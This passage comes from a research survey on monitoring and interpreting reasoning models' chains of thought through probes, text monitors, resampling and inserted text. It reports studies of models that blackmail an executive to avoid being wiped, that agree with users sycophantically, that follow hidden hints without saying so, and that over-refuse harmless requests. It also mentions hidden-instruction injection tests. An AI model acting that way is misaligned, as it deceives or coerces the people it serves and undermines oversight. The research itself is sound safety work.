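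They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model respond from there, and an automatic judge labelled the response safe or unsafe. The probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer activation at the end of the sentence, reduced to 50 dimensions to limit overfitting. They compared it with text-based methods, including GPT-4.1, a ModernBERT text classifier they trained on the same task, and the benchmarks' own harmfulness classifiers applied to the reasoning.

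Seven graduate students also made predictions for 60 examples, and the probe, trained on 100 examples, did better than all of them. The students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews afterwards showed that they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe significantly outperforms every text-based method, but their results on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, only partly support this. F1 balances the share of predicted safe responses that were safe against the share of safe responses that the method found, at one chosen threshold. PR-AUC summarises the same trade-off over all thresholds.

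| Model | Probe, F1 | Best text method, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text method, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe leads by a wide margin on s1.1-7B, and it also leads for that model on two other benchmarks. On the two distilled models, it leads only on F1. A harmfulness classifier that flags the worst paragraph of the reasoning matches the probe on PR-AUC for Qwen and beats it for Llama, without any training on these models' responses. The probe's F1 lead on the distilled models may therefore come mostly from a better choice of threshold.

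The probe could also use activations after 20 sentences to predict whether a response generated up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Part of this success may come from the request itself, since models refuse some requests far more often than others. Comparing this probe with one on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, would show how much the reasoning adds.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, followed a probe's output through both the prompt and the reasoning. They ran it at every token on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and called the resulting series of probabilities a trajectory. A probe that reads only the current token gives an erratic series, with an average jump of 0.26 from one token to the next. They therefore pool over all tokens so far. A small network first transforms each activation into a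 vector z_i, and the pooled vector keeps the largest value seen in each coordinate:

$$\bar{z}_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

The probe's probability can still go down as well as up, because the final layer may give a coordinate a negative weight.

Max-pooled probes averaged an AUROC of 92.5% on harmful and harmless requests from the WildGuardMix dataset, while probes that read only the last token averaged 72.0%. An ICML abstract by Chrabąszcz and colleagues had also reported near-chance performance for average pooling, but in the fuller results it is only 1.1 points behind max pooling. Three language models that read the chain of thought and predicted whether the response would be harmful scored between 66.0% and 87.8%. The max-pooled probes trained on the models' own responses scored between 93.4% and 97.2%.

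Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained probes on texts whose labels came with the dataset and did not depend on the model's later behaviour. Each text was placed in a template that asked the model whether the text was harmful. For the Llama and Qwen models, these probes came within three points of those trained on the model's own responses. The paper presents this as a way to get training data with little effort. It also suggests that the probes rely heavily on how harmful the material in the model's context is, which would explain why they can predict behaviour that was not in their training data. The reasoning does seem to add information, since the average trajectories separate where it begins, and the probability of harm drops clearly for responses that turn out safe.

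A probe would be most useful when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, which happened in 3 to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. The probes caught only about 40% of these harmful responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases. A second classifier, which used features of the trajectory's shape such as slope, volatility and peaks, did slightly better in most comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

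The shape of the trajectory helped much more when the requests came from a different dataset. Probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested on another safety dataset, Aegis, scored from 30.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 87.5% for Qwen3-4B. A score as far below 50% as Gemma's means the probe tended to rank safe responses as more dangerous than harmful ones. A trajectory classifier, also trained only on WildGuardMix, raised Gemma's score to 80.2%, and training that classifier on Aegis raised it to 93.3%. For Qwen3-4B, the trajectory classifier without Aegis training was no better than the probe.

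### Nine tasks where reading the text often fails

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (ICML 2026) introduces nine tasks on which human reviewers and monitors with carefully optimised prompts often did no better than chance. Ivanova and colleagues describe the tasks in detail in a forum version. They tested methods for each task on data like the training data (in distribution) and on a different kind of data (out of distribution).

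They set most labels by resampling. To label whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, for example, they ran it 50 times from the same partial text and kept the case only if at least 45 runs agreed. They also balanced the test cases by length, since a long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end.

For the seven tasks with two possible outcomes, the score is the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

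$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and always predicting "yes" scores 0. In the forum version, the monitor was GPT-5.2, with or without a few labelled examples. The trained methods were three kinds of probe and a text classifier based on TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are. One of the probes used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features.

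| What the method has to predict | Results in the forum version |
|---|---|
| Whether Qwen will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Out of distribution, all probes had an AUROC above 0.90, while monitors did worse than chance |
| Whether Gemma 3 27B, after repeated failure, will use a command to delete itself | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes led |
| Whether a chain of thought will raise or lower the confidence Qwen later reports | No method above 0.48 in distribution; all near chance outside it |
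| Whether Qwen agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion | Monitor 0.825 and linear probe 0.809 in distribution; both at chance outside it |
| Whether Qwen followed a hint from a "Stanford professor" | Monitors led in distribution (0.77); an attention probe led outside it (0.67) |
| Whether an answer is one Qwen rarely gives to that question | Most methods barely above chance out of distribution |
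| Whether a chain of thought is unusually long for its question | Monitors did best, with an attention probe about level with the strong ones |
| How undecided Qwen is at a given sentence | An attention probe explained 42% of the variance in distribution; every method was worse than guessing the mean outside it |
| Which earlier sentences to keep so that the answer changes least | No method did well |

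The professor's hint always pointed to the correct answer, so a monitor could not succeed by checking the answer. Even so, GPT-5.2 did better than the probes in distribution. When the questions changed from moral dilemmas to everyday physical problems, the monitor without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46, and the word-based classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The ranking of methods in distribution is therefore a poor guide to which will still perform well on new questions.

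On the stopping task, the monitors' main fault was predicting a stop in at least 93% of out-of-distribution cases, when the true rate was half. The word-based classifier did far better, although it also saw only the text. The text therefore contained useful signs that Qwen was about to stop, and GPT-5.2 missed them. The trained methods had learned from 46,160 examples, while the monitors were given a handful at most, and Ivanova and colleagues warn against concluding that probes are better at monitoring in general.

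Some of the other gaps come from thresholds. On the self-deletion task, the probes and the monitors that gave a confidence score ranked the conversations about equally well (their AUROCs were similar), but the probes outperformed the monitors because their thresholds suited the test cases better. Thresholds also explain much of the drop on the opinion task, where the methods could still partly rank new cases but the old threshold no longer worked. Users would need some labelled examples from the new setting just to choose a threshold.

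The ICML paper added human reviewers and a language model agent with interpretability tools. Trained classifiers, the agent and the monitors each did best on different tasks. A combination selected from all the methods by their in-distribution results beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks when tested out of distribution.

### Whether activations are more honest than text

Chan and colleagues describe activations as a more reliable signal than text that is often unfaithful. But activations aren't statements, so they can't be honest or dishonest. A researcher reads the output of a probe, and what that output means depends on the labels used to train the probe.

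In the opinion task, Ivanova and colleagues labelled a response as sycophantic if the user's opinion reliably shifted Qwen's answers to that question. But Qwen was often already unsure about the questions on which it was easily swayed. A baseline that used only Qwen's uncertainty during the reasoning, measured by forced answering, reached an AUROC of 0.83. A probe that does well on this task may therefore be detecting uncertainty rather than anything specific to sycophancy.

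Probe errors can also look like dishonest reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) measures how often a probe's reading agrees with the chain of thought. Its probes were right on 83 to 91% of new examples, so even if every chain of thought were accurate, the probes would disagree with them in roughly 9 to 17% of cases.

The best evidence that activations contain information beyond the text comes from comparisons with a text classifier trained on the same task. On s1.1-7B, Chan and colleagues' probe had a PR-AUC of 73.3 on StrongReject, compared with 47.9 for the trained ModernBERT classifier. The gap was smaller on HarmBench, where the probe scored 82.9 and ModernBERT scored 73.3. For this model at least, the outcome was easier to predict from the activations than from the text. However, a better text classifier might have extracted more from the text, and the results on the distilled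 models suggest that the probe's advantage varies by model.

### Turning an activation into a sentence

Unlike a probe, which detects only the property its labels define, an activation verbalizer doesn't need a property chosen in advance. The verbalizer is a copy of the model trained to describe a single activation in ordinary language. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The verbalizer is not given the prompt or the model's next word.

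Such a tool would be especially useful for reasoning that a model does in a single forward pass (one run through its layers), without writing anything down. Researchers tested this on about 900 competition mathematics problems, using open verbalizers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, and the verbalizers described the activation at the last token before the answer.

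Their descriptions showed signs of the calculation, but not reliably. On the 123 easiest problems, when Gemma's answer was correct, the description mentioned it 84% of the time and singled it out from other candidates 42% of the time. When the answer was wrong, the description mentioned it 47% of the time and singled it out in none of 78 cases. Only 16% of the descriptions before correct answers looked anything like a chain of thought. Llama's results were similar, and Qwen's were much worse. The verbalizer may not have caused some of these failures, because the activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, where the model may not yet have reached an answer.

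A fluent description can be wrong because training doesn't check whether it is true. The description only has to help the reconstructor, and a good guess at the problem and its answer may do that. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten attempts helped the reconstructor as much as the real description did.

The descriptions can also be too coarse to capture the details of a calculation. One way to measure this is to divide the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation:

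$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{h} - h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{h} - h\rVert^2}$$

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average, all scaled to the same length. A value above 1 means h̄ is closer to h than ĥ is. For versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the value was above 1 for all three verbalizers, though Gemma's picked up some of the difference in price.

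The verbalizer's description may be a guess even when it fits the model's mistake. When Gemma gave a wrong answer to a problem about numbers with composite neighbours, the verbalizer described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime", which matched the wrong answer exactly. But Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the description.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations. Given the activations over a whole problem, an oracle for Qwen3-8B could reliably produce a convincing solution that led to the right answer. It did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it on its own.

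## Stopping the chain of thought and sampling it again

Researchers can use forced answering or resampling to find out whether a written step affects the answer. Both methods require only software that lets the model continue a half-finished response, not access to its activations.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Bogdan and colleagues trace forced answering back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, who also tested chains of thought by adding mistakes to them and paraphrasing them. To score a sentence S_i, the researcher samples 100 forced answers with the cut just before it and 100 with the cut just after it. If F is the phrase that demands a result, the score is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

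$$\text{forced}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid S_{1:i-1}, F)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_{1:i}, F)\,\big]$$

This measures how much the sentence changes the answer the model can give immediately. Boppana and colleagues used the method to find out when an answer becomes available, and it measures the right quantity for that. But it underrates early steps that reliably lead to later ones. Suppose the reasoning about the tickets opens with "First I need the total cost, then I subtract it from 20." A model forced to answer right there may guess as badly as it would have before the sentence. The forced answer becomes 8 only after the model writes 20 − 12 = 8. The method therefore attributes nearly all of the change to the subtraction, even though the model may do that subtraction almost every time once it has written the plan.

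Bogdan and colleagues found a case like this when they asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and the zero in front of it doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, which later gave it 19. When the researchers let the model continue freely, its accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering didn't show this change, presumably because at sentence 13 the model had a better plan but no new result.

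### Letting the model write on

Resampling measures the effect of a sentence on everything the model goes on to write. Bogdan and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Delete S_i and everything after it, and generate 100 rollouts from there. Each begins with a replacement sentence T_i.
2. Restore S_i and generate 100 rollouts from the point just after it.
3. Among the rollouts without S_i, drop those in which T_i means much the same as S_i.
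4. Compute the KL divergence between the final answers of the remaining rollouts and those of the rollouts with S_i.

They call the result counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here A is the final answer with the sentence, A′ is the final answer without it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Meanings are compared using an embedding model, a small network that turns each sentence into a vector. T_i counts as different if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8.

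The base-16 example shows why similar replacements are dropped. One replacement for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", and that rollout also reached 19. Counting it as a rollout without the idea would understate the idea's importance. Replacements that started converting individual digits to binary led to wrong answers.

As an illustration, suppose the answers 8 and 6 split 0.7 to 0.3 without a sentence and 0.2 to 0.8 with it. Then

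$$0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} = 0.877 - 0.294 \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This sentence did harm, since 8 is correct. But a sentence that raised the share of 8 from 0.3 to 0.8 would also score 0.58, because KL divergence has no direction.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to the measure for this reason, and also because it counts shifts between answers that nobody is interested in. They use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning, which is the change in the probability of one chosen answer a:

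$$\text{Adv}(S_i) = \Pr(A = a \mid S_{1:i}) - \Pr(A = a \mid S_{1:i-1})$$

The harmful sentence has an advantage of −0.5 for the answer 8, and the helpful one has +0.5. The advantage can be measured for the correct answer or for the one the model originally gave. Du and colleagues don't filter out similar replacements, so their baseline is what the model would typically have written next.

### Planning and calculation

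Bogdan and colleagues applied both forced answering and resampling to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Resampling is only informative if the answer can vary, so they ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH dataset problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each, they took one correct and one incorrect response, giving 20 responses averaging 144 sentences. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function. About a third were active computation, with smaller shares of fact retrieval, plan generation and uncertainty management (expressions of doubt and changes of approach).

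Computation sentences had the highest average importance under forced answering, but planning and uncertainty management ranked highest under resampling. The researchers argue that this is because earlier sentences often predetermine the calculations. Deleting "6 × 65536 = 393216" and resampling from the same plan will usually produce the same multiplication, while deleting the sentence that chose the plan may lead the model to a different approach. In support of this, resampling replaced planning and uncertainty management sentences with different ones more often than it did computation sentences. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same ranking under resampling on the same problems.

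Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the reversal. KL divergence can't be negative, so noise inflates the average. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same two-answer distribution typically differ by about 0.01 nats, and smaller sets differ by more. Computation sentences have fewer dissimilar replacements to compare, so noise should have raised their scores, not lowered them.

The similarity filter could be a more serious problem. "The tickets cost 12 euros" and "The tickets cost 14 euros" lead to different answers, but an embedding model may give them nearly the same embedding. If so, step 3 removes the rollouts in which an arithmetic slip changed the outcome, which makes computation look less important than it is.

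Du and colleagues used no such filter and found a larger role for computation. They ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and counted how often a step changed the probability of the model's original answer by more than 0.1. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model used its thinking mode and answered correctly, computation and uncertainty management steps most often caused such a change. In incorrect responses, the most influential category was stating the final answer, which had the lowest counterfactual importance of any category in Bogdan and colleagues' data. Du and colleagues used smaller models and treated whole paragraphs as steps, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. Both support the importance of doubt and reconsideration, but the claim that planning matters more than calculation is less secure.

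Even within a category, the wording of a step doesn't reliably predict its effect. In one geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two similar sentences in which the model suspected an error. The one about the problem setup had no effect, but the one about the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it exposed a sign error.

Resampling can also measure how much one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues take the probability that the later sentence appears when the earlier one is present, and subtract the probability that it appears when the earlier one is replaced with a dissimilar sentence. In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in page numbers, the model calculated a difference of 89. This raised by 0.24 the probability that it would next remark on how large the difference was. The remark in turn raised the probability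 of a step-by-step recheck by 0.32. The paper also examines such links through attention, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same content later. If "I should check this in decimal" is deleted at sentence 13, for example, the model may write something equivalent at sentence 16. The rollouts without the original sentence then still contain its content, which shrinks the measured effect.

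Macar and colleagues handle this by deleting the idea again each time it comes back. After each resample, they look for the new sentence T_j that is closest in meaning to the original. If its similarity is above a threshold τ, they delete that sentence, resample from its position and look again. The resilience of S_i is the number of rounds in which the idea returned before the first round in which it didn't:

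$$\text{resilience}(S_i) = \min\Big\{k \ge 0 : \max_j \cos\big(S_i, T^{(k)}_j\big) \le \tau \Big\}$$

Here k = 0 is the first resample, and a fixed maximum stops the procedure if the idea never goes away. The stricter measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++, then uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to S_i appears at any later position:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

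Models can also make up for a lost step without restating it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a negative result from changing or removing single steps while leaving the rest of the chain intact. It attributes this result to redundancy, since the model could recover the correct answer from the other steps.

Counterfactual++, the stricter measure, also has a drawback. It selects rollouts by everything that follows the replacement sentence, whereas counterfactual importance selects them by the replacement sentence alone. A chain of thought in which an idea never appears may differ from the others in many ways, and counterfactual++ attributes all of those differences to the missing idea.

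### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used these measures to test whether the reasons a model gives for blackmail cause it to blackmail. In the scenario, an AI email assistant called Alex learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will have Alex wiped at 5 pm. The researchers took 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model classified the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

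Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was 0.001 to 0.003 nats. A value of 0.003 nats is the difference between an even split and a split of about 54 to 46, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a single comparison with 100 rollouts on each side. Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly equal for all categories, but sentences that formed a plan stood out under the stricter counterfactual++ measure.

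The high score for planning is partly due to how the measure selects rollouts. A typical planning sentence proposes an email threatening to expose the affair. If no such proposal appears anywhere in the reasoning, the model probably won't send the threat, whatever the reason. The same bias would tend to inflate the score for self-preservation, so its low score is more convincing than planning's high one. Inserting self-preservation sentences also barely changed the blackmail rate.

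Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't take it as proof that self-preservation plays no role. Every rollout starts from the same emails about the planned wipe, so any inclination they give the model to avoid being wiped is present with or without the sentence, and the comparison can't detect it. The measure also removes one statement at a time, so a differently worded version can remain. The result therefore shows only that the models could drop the stated reason without changing what they did.

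### Moving biased reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to find out how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They used the 40 hinted questions described earlier, each with a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

The researchers cut each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and placed the text before the cut under the same question, with the hint removed. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B then completed each partial chain 100 times. The hint could therefore affect the answer only through the sentences the model had written while the hint was in the prompt.

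The more of the transplanted text the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model without the hint didn't immediately detect a problem and backtrack.

Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and the last sentences often almost state it. The gradual rise is more informative, because the curve would have stayed flat and then jumped if the model had reasoned normally and switched to the hinted answer near the end. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full set of responses, the word "Wait" occurred 30% less often with a hint. They call this effect of the hint "nudged reasoning", and contrast it with the view that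 the model knows its answer from the start and makes up an argument for it.

The experiment shows that the reasoning text alone can carry the bias, but it does not rule out other routes. While the hint is in the prompt, later tokens can attend to it directly. Comparing rollouts from the same sentence with and without the hint in the prompt would measure how much this direct attention adds to the bias.

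A stronger cue can have a very different effect. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue that the author was not in the wrong. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. With it, only 15% did, and in the example they show, the answer was nearly certain from the beginning. Reasoning like this is closer to arguing for a conclusion already reached. But the model agreed with their cue 95% of the time, whereas Macar and colleagues note that hints like theirs usually fail to change the answer. The idea of nudging may therefore fit weak hints better than strong ones.

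The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* also argues that monitoring the chain of thought remains useful for safety, because nudged reasoning may produce some harmful behaviour but can't support complex scheming. The hint experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since choosing the wrong option in a quiz requires no hidden planning.

### Sampling error and length limits

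Each position in a chain of thought has its own set of rollouts, with its own random error. With 100 rollouts and a true share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the similarity filter leaves only ten rollouts, the margin rises to about 31 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable below about ten dissimilar replacements, and Du and colleagues point out that this shortage is most common where the model is nearly certain what to write next.

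Testing each sentence separately produces more false alarms in longer chains of thought. With 144 sentences and the usual 5% significance level, there would be about seven false alarms even if no sentence mattered. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of steps had a clear effect when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned without its thinking mode. That would be about three steps in a response of that length, so false alarms could easily outnumber real effects.

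To solve this, they treat the probability of the final answer as constant over stretches of text and search for the points where it jumps, so that all the rollouts within a stretch count towards the same estimate. They generate 50 rollouts per step and accept a jump only if it is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1. *Forking Fast* (2026) applies a similar procedure to answers with more than two possible values, and pools the counts from neighbouring positions. The work behind it found that with very many samples, the answer distribution becomes smooth almost everywhere and changes suddenly at only a few points.

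But a search for jumps will miss gradual change. The bias from the professor's hint might never move the answer by 0.1 in one sentence, even though it ends in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues' data suggest gradual change is common. When Qwen3-1.7B reached a wrong answer in thinking mode, the probability of that answer had climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. So a small share of influential steps doesn't mean the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

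The similarity threshold is another source of uncertainty. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between deleted sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, however similar the model's alternatives are. Macar and colleagues also use a median, but with a different embedding model, so a pair of sentences may count as different in one study and similar in the other. Resilience and counterfactual++ are especially sensitive to the threshold because they apply it to every later sentence, and a stricter threshold would make ideas seem to disappear sooner.

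The limit on a continuation's length can also affect the results. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut off the reasoning of two small models at increasing lengths and sampled four continuations each time, with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. A sudden rise in the success rate looked like a breakthrough, but on some problems it occurred because the remaining work had become short enough to finish within the limit. When the limit was 4,096 tokens, these problems could be solved from the first 16 tokens of reasoning.

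To separate the two explanations, Bulut compared each continuation with new attempts from scratch that had the same total number of tokens:

$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat{p}(t; B) - \hat{R}(t + B)$$

The first term is the success rate after t tokens of existing reasoning with B more allowed, and the second is the success rate of a fresh start with t + B tokens. Out of 178 combinations of problem and model, only one showed a large advantage that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens couldn't match. Breakthroughs may be more common than this suggests, because only 51 of the combinations could have shown one. Of the rest, 84 were never solved and 43 were solved almost from the start.

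In all nine cases where Bulut could match the number of tokens exactly, continuing the existing reasoning succeeded more often than starting again, by a median of 31 percentage points. The existing reasoning mostly saved tokens, since a long enough fresh attempt usually reached the same success threshold. Any resampling study that limits the length of its rollouts needs to compare against fresh attempts with a matched number of tokens before it concludes that a sentence led to the solution.

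### Cost

A chain of thought with 144 sentences requires 14,400 rollouts at 100 per sentence. The rollouts after one sentence can also serve as the rollouts without the next, so the number doesn't double. Responses in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged about 4,200 tokens. If each rollout is about as long as the text it replaces, rollouts average half that length, and analysing one response takes roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the computation it requires, and they consider it better suited to studying responses afterwards than to monitoring them live.

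One way to reduce the computation is to spread the rollouts over many responses. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé but only one rollout per sentence, grouped similar sentences, and measured how much each group changed the rate of "yes" answers. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the decision was already clear from the preceding text. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview raised the rate of "yes" for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

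The smaller effects are less reliable. The paper reports that sentences describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged a "no", but "So maybe he's overqualified" appears among the most favourable sentences for four of the résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points. Averaging over many responses gives a precise estimate only if the sentences in a group have the same effect.

Deleting steps without generating new text takes less compute than resampling. AttriCoT, from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), removes different combinations of steps, measures how the probability of the existing later text changes, and fits a linear model to estimate each step's contribution. The number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But the model has to process text with gaps that it might never have produced, and the method can't show what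 the model would have written instead.

Simply asking another model which steps matter doesn't work well. Du and colleagues had several Qwen models read responses and rate each step. On problems similar to the training data, the best score without special training was about a ninth of the ceiling set by noise in the rollouts. Training helped with incorrect responses, where the PR-AUC reached 0.28 to 0.30 against a conservative ceiling of about 0.6. For correct responses, the PR-AUC was at most 0.10 against a ceiling above 0.5. Some of the success on incorrect responses may come from recognising sentences that state the final answer, which are often influential in those responses.

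### Effects of text

Resampling supports a causal claim about the text. All rollouts from the same point start in the same internal state and diverge only through random sampling. If the answers differ depending on which sentence came next, the sentence caused the difference, because the state before it was the same.

When a sentence has a large effect on the outcome, the cause may be its wording rather than its meaning. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), an earlier study that resampled GPT-3.5 token by token, found that the outcome sometimes depended on a single token, and that some of these tokens were space characters. Comparing several paraphrases that the model itself produced at the same point would help show whether the meaning or the wording was responsible.

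Resampling can't show whether a sentence with no measurable effect was necessary or ignored. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression step by step and always gets it right. Each step may be necessary for the calculation, but each has an advantage of zero because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. A sentence that the model ignores can also have an advantage of zero. Resampling also can't show which layers or attention heads carry a sentence's influence forward. To answer either question, researchers have to prevent the model from using the sentence or replace it with something the model wouldn't have written.

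## Writing new text into the chain of thought

In 2023, before today's reasoning models existed, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model relied on its written reasoning. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter chat model to think step by step about eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it wrote four sentences of reasoning on average. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there.

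They plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake, and took the area over the curve (AOC). If m_n(x) is the share of unchanged answers when a fraction x of an n-sentence chain comes first, and w_n is the share of chains with n sentences, then

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \left(1 - \int_0^1 m_n(x)\,dx\right)$$

An AOC of 0 means the model always kept its original answer, and 0.5 means it gave a different one half the time on average.

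| Questions | AOC, cuts | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. But a model can rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the edits changed many answers, although reasoning had raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

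Inserted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on all eight sets. One reason may be that a false step can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no reasoning. Another possible reason is that the text after a mistake is a new random sample, which could have ended in a different answer even without the mistake. Resampling from the same point with the original sentence in place would separate these effects by measuring how often the answer changes without a mistake.

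Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on a code hidden in the wording. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness and don't claim that passing it proves the reasoning faithful. All four tests are still in use, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares reasoning in languages with more and less training data.

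### Putting instructions into the reasoning

Inserted text can also help a model. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes software that watches the reasoning r as the model writes it. When the reasoning ends with one of a set S of trigger strings, the software appends a prepared text v. Otherwise the model writes its next token as usual:

$$r_{\le i} = \begin{cases} [\,r_{<i},\; v\,] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } S \\ [\,r_{<i},\; \mathrm{LM}(x, r_{<i})\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

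Here x is the prompt, and LM gives the model's next token. The trigger can be a word such as "wait", but the main experiments used the marker that opens the reasoning, so the inserted text came before anything the model wrote. If a user asked for an itinerary without commas, the reasoning began with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

On IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with requirements that software can check, this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points in four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. A second test, SEP, hides an unrelated instruction in the material the model has to work on. The score is the percentage of hidden instructions the model ignores:

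| Model | Original prompt | Reminder in the prompt | Sentence in the reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

The paper attributes the gains to attention, because its attention maps show that later reasoning attends strongly to the inserted sentence and hardly at all to instructions in the prompt. This doesn't fully explain the results, since inserting a sentence in the reasoning didn't always work better than putting a reminder in the prompt. It worked better for two of the four models, equally well for one, and worse for QwQ-32B. Using both was best for every model, so some of the benefit may come from giving the instruction twice.

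The researchers also tested safety by opening the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Without this sentence, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe requests in the XSTest benchmark. Adding it raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests, with their rate falling by less than two points, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell further. A longer safety text made the models refuse more of both the unsafe and the harmless requests. The original sentence had less effect when placed in the middle or near the end of the reasoning, perhaps because the earlier reasoning had already determined how the model would respond.

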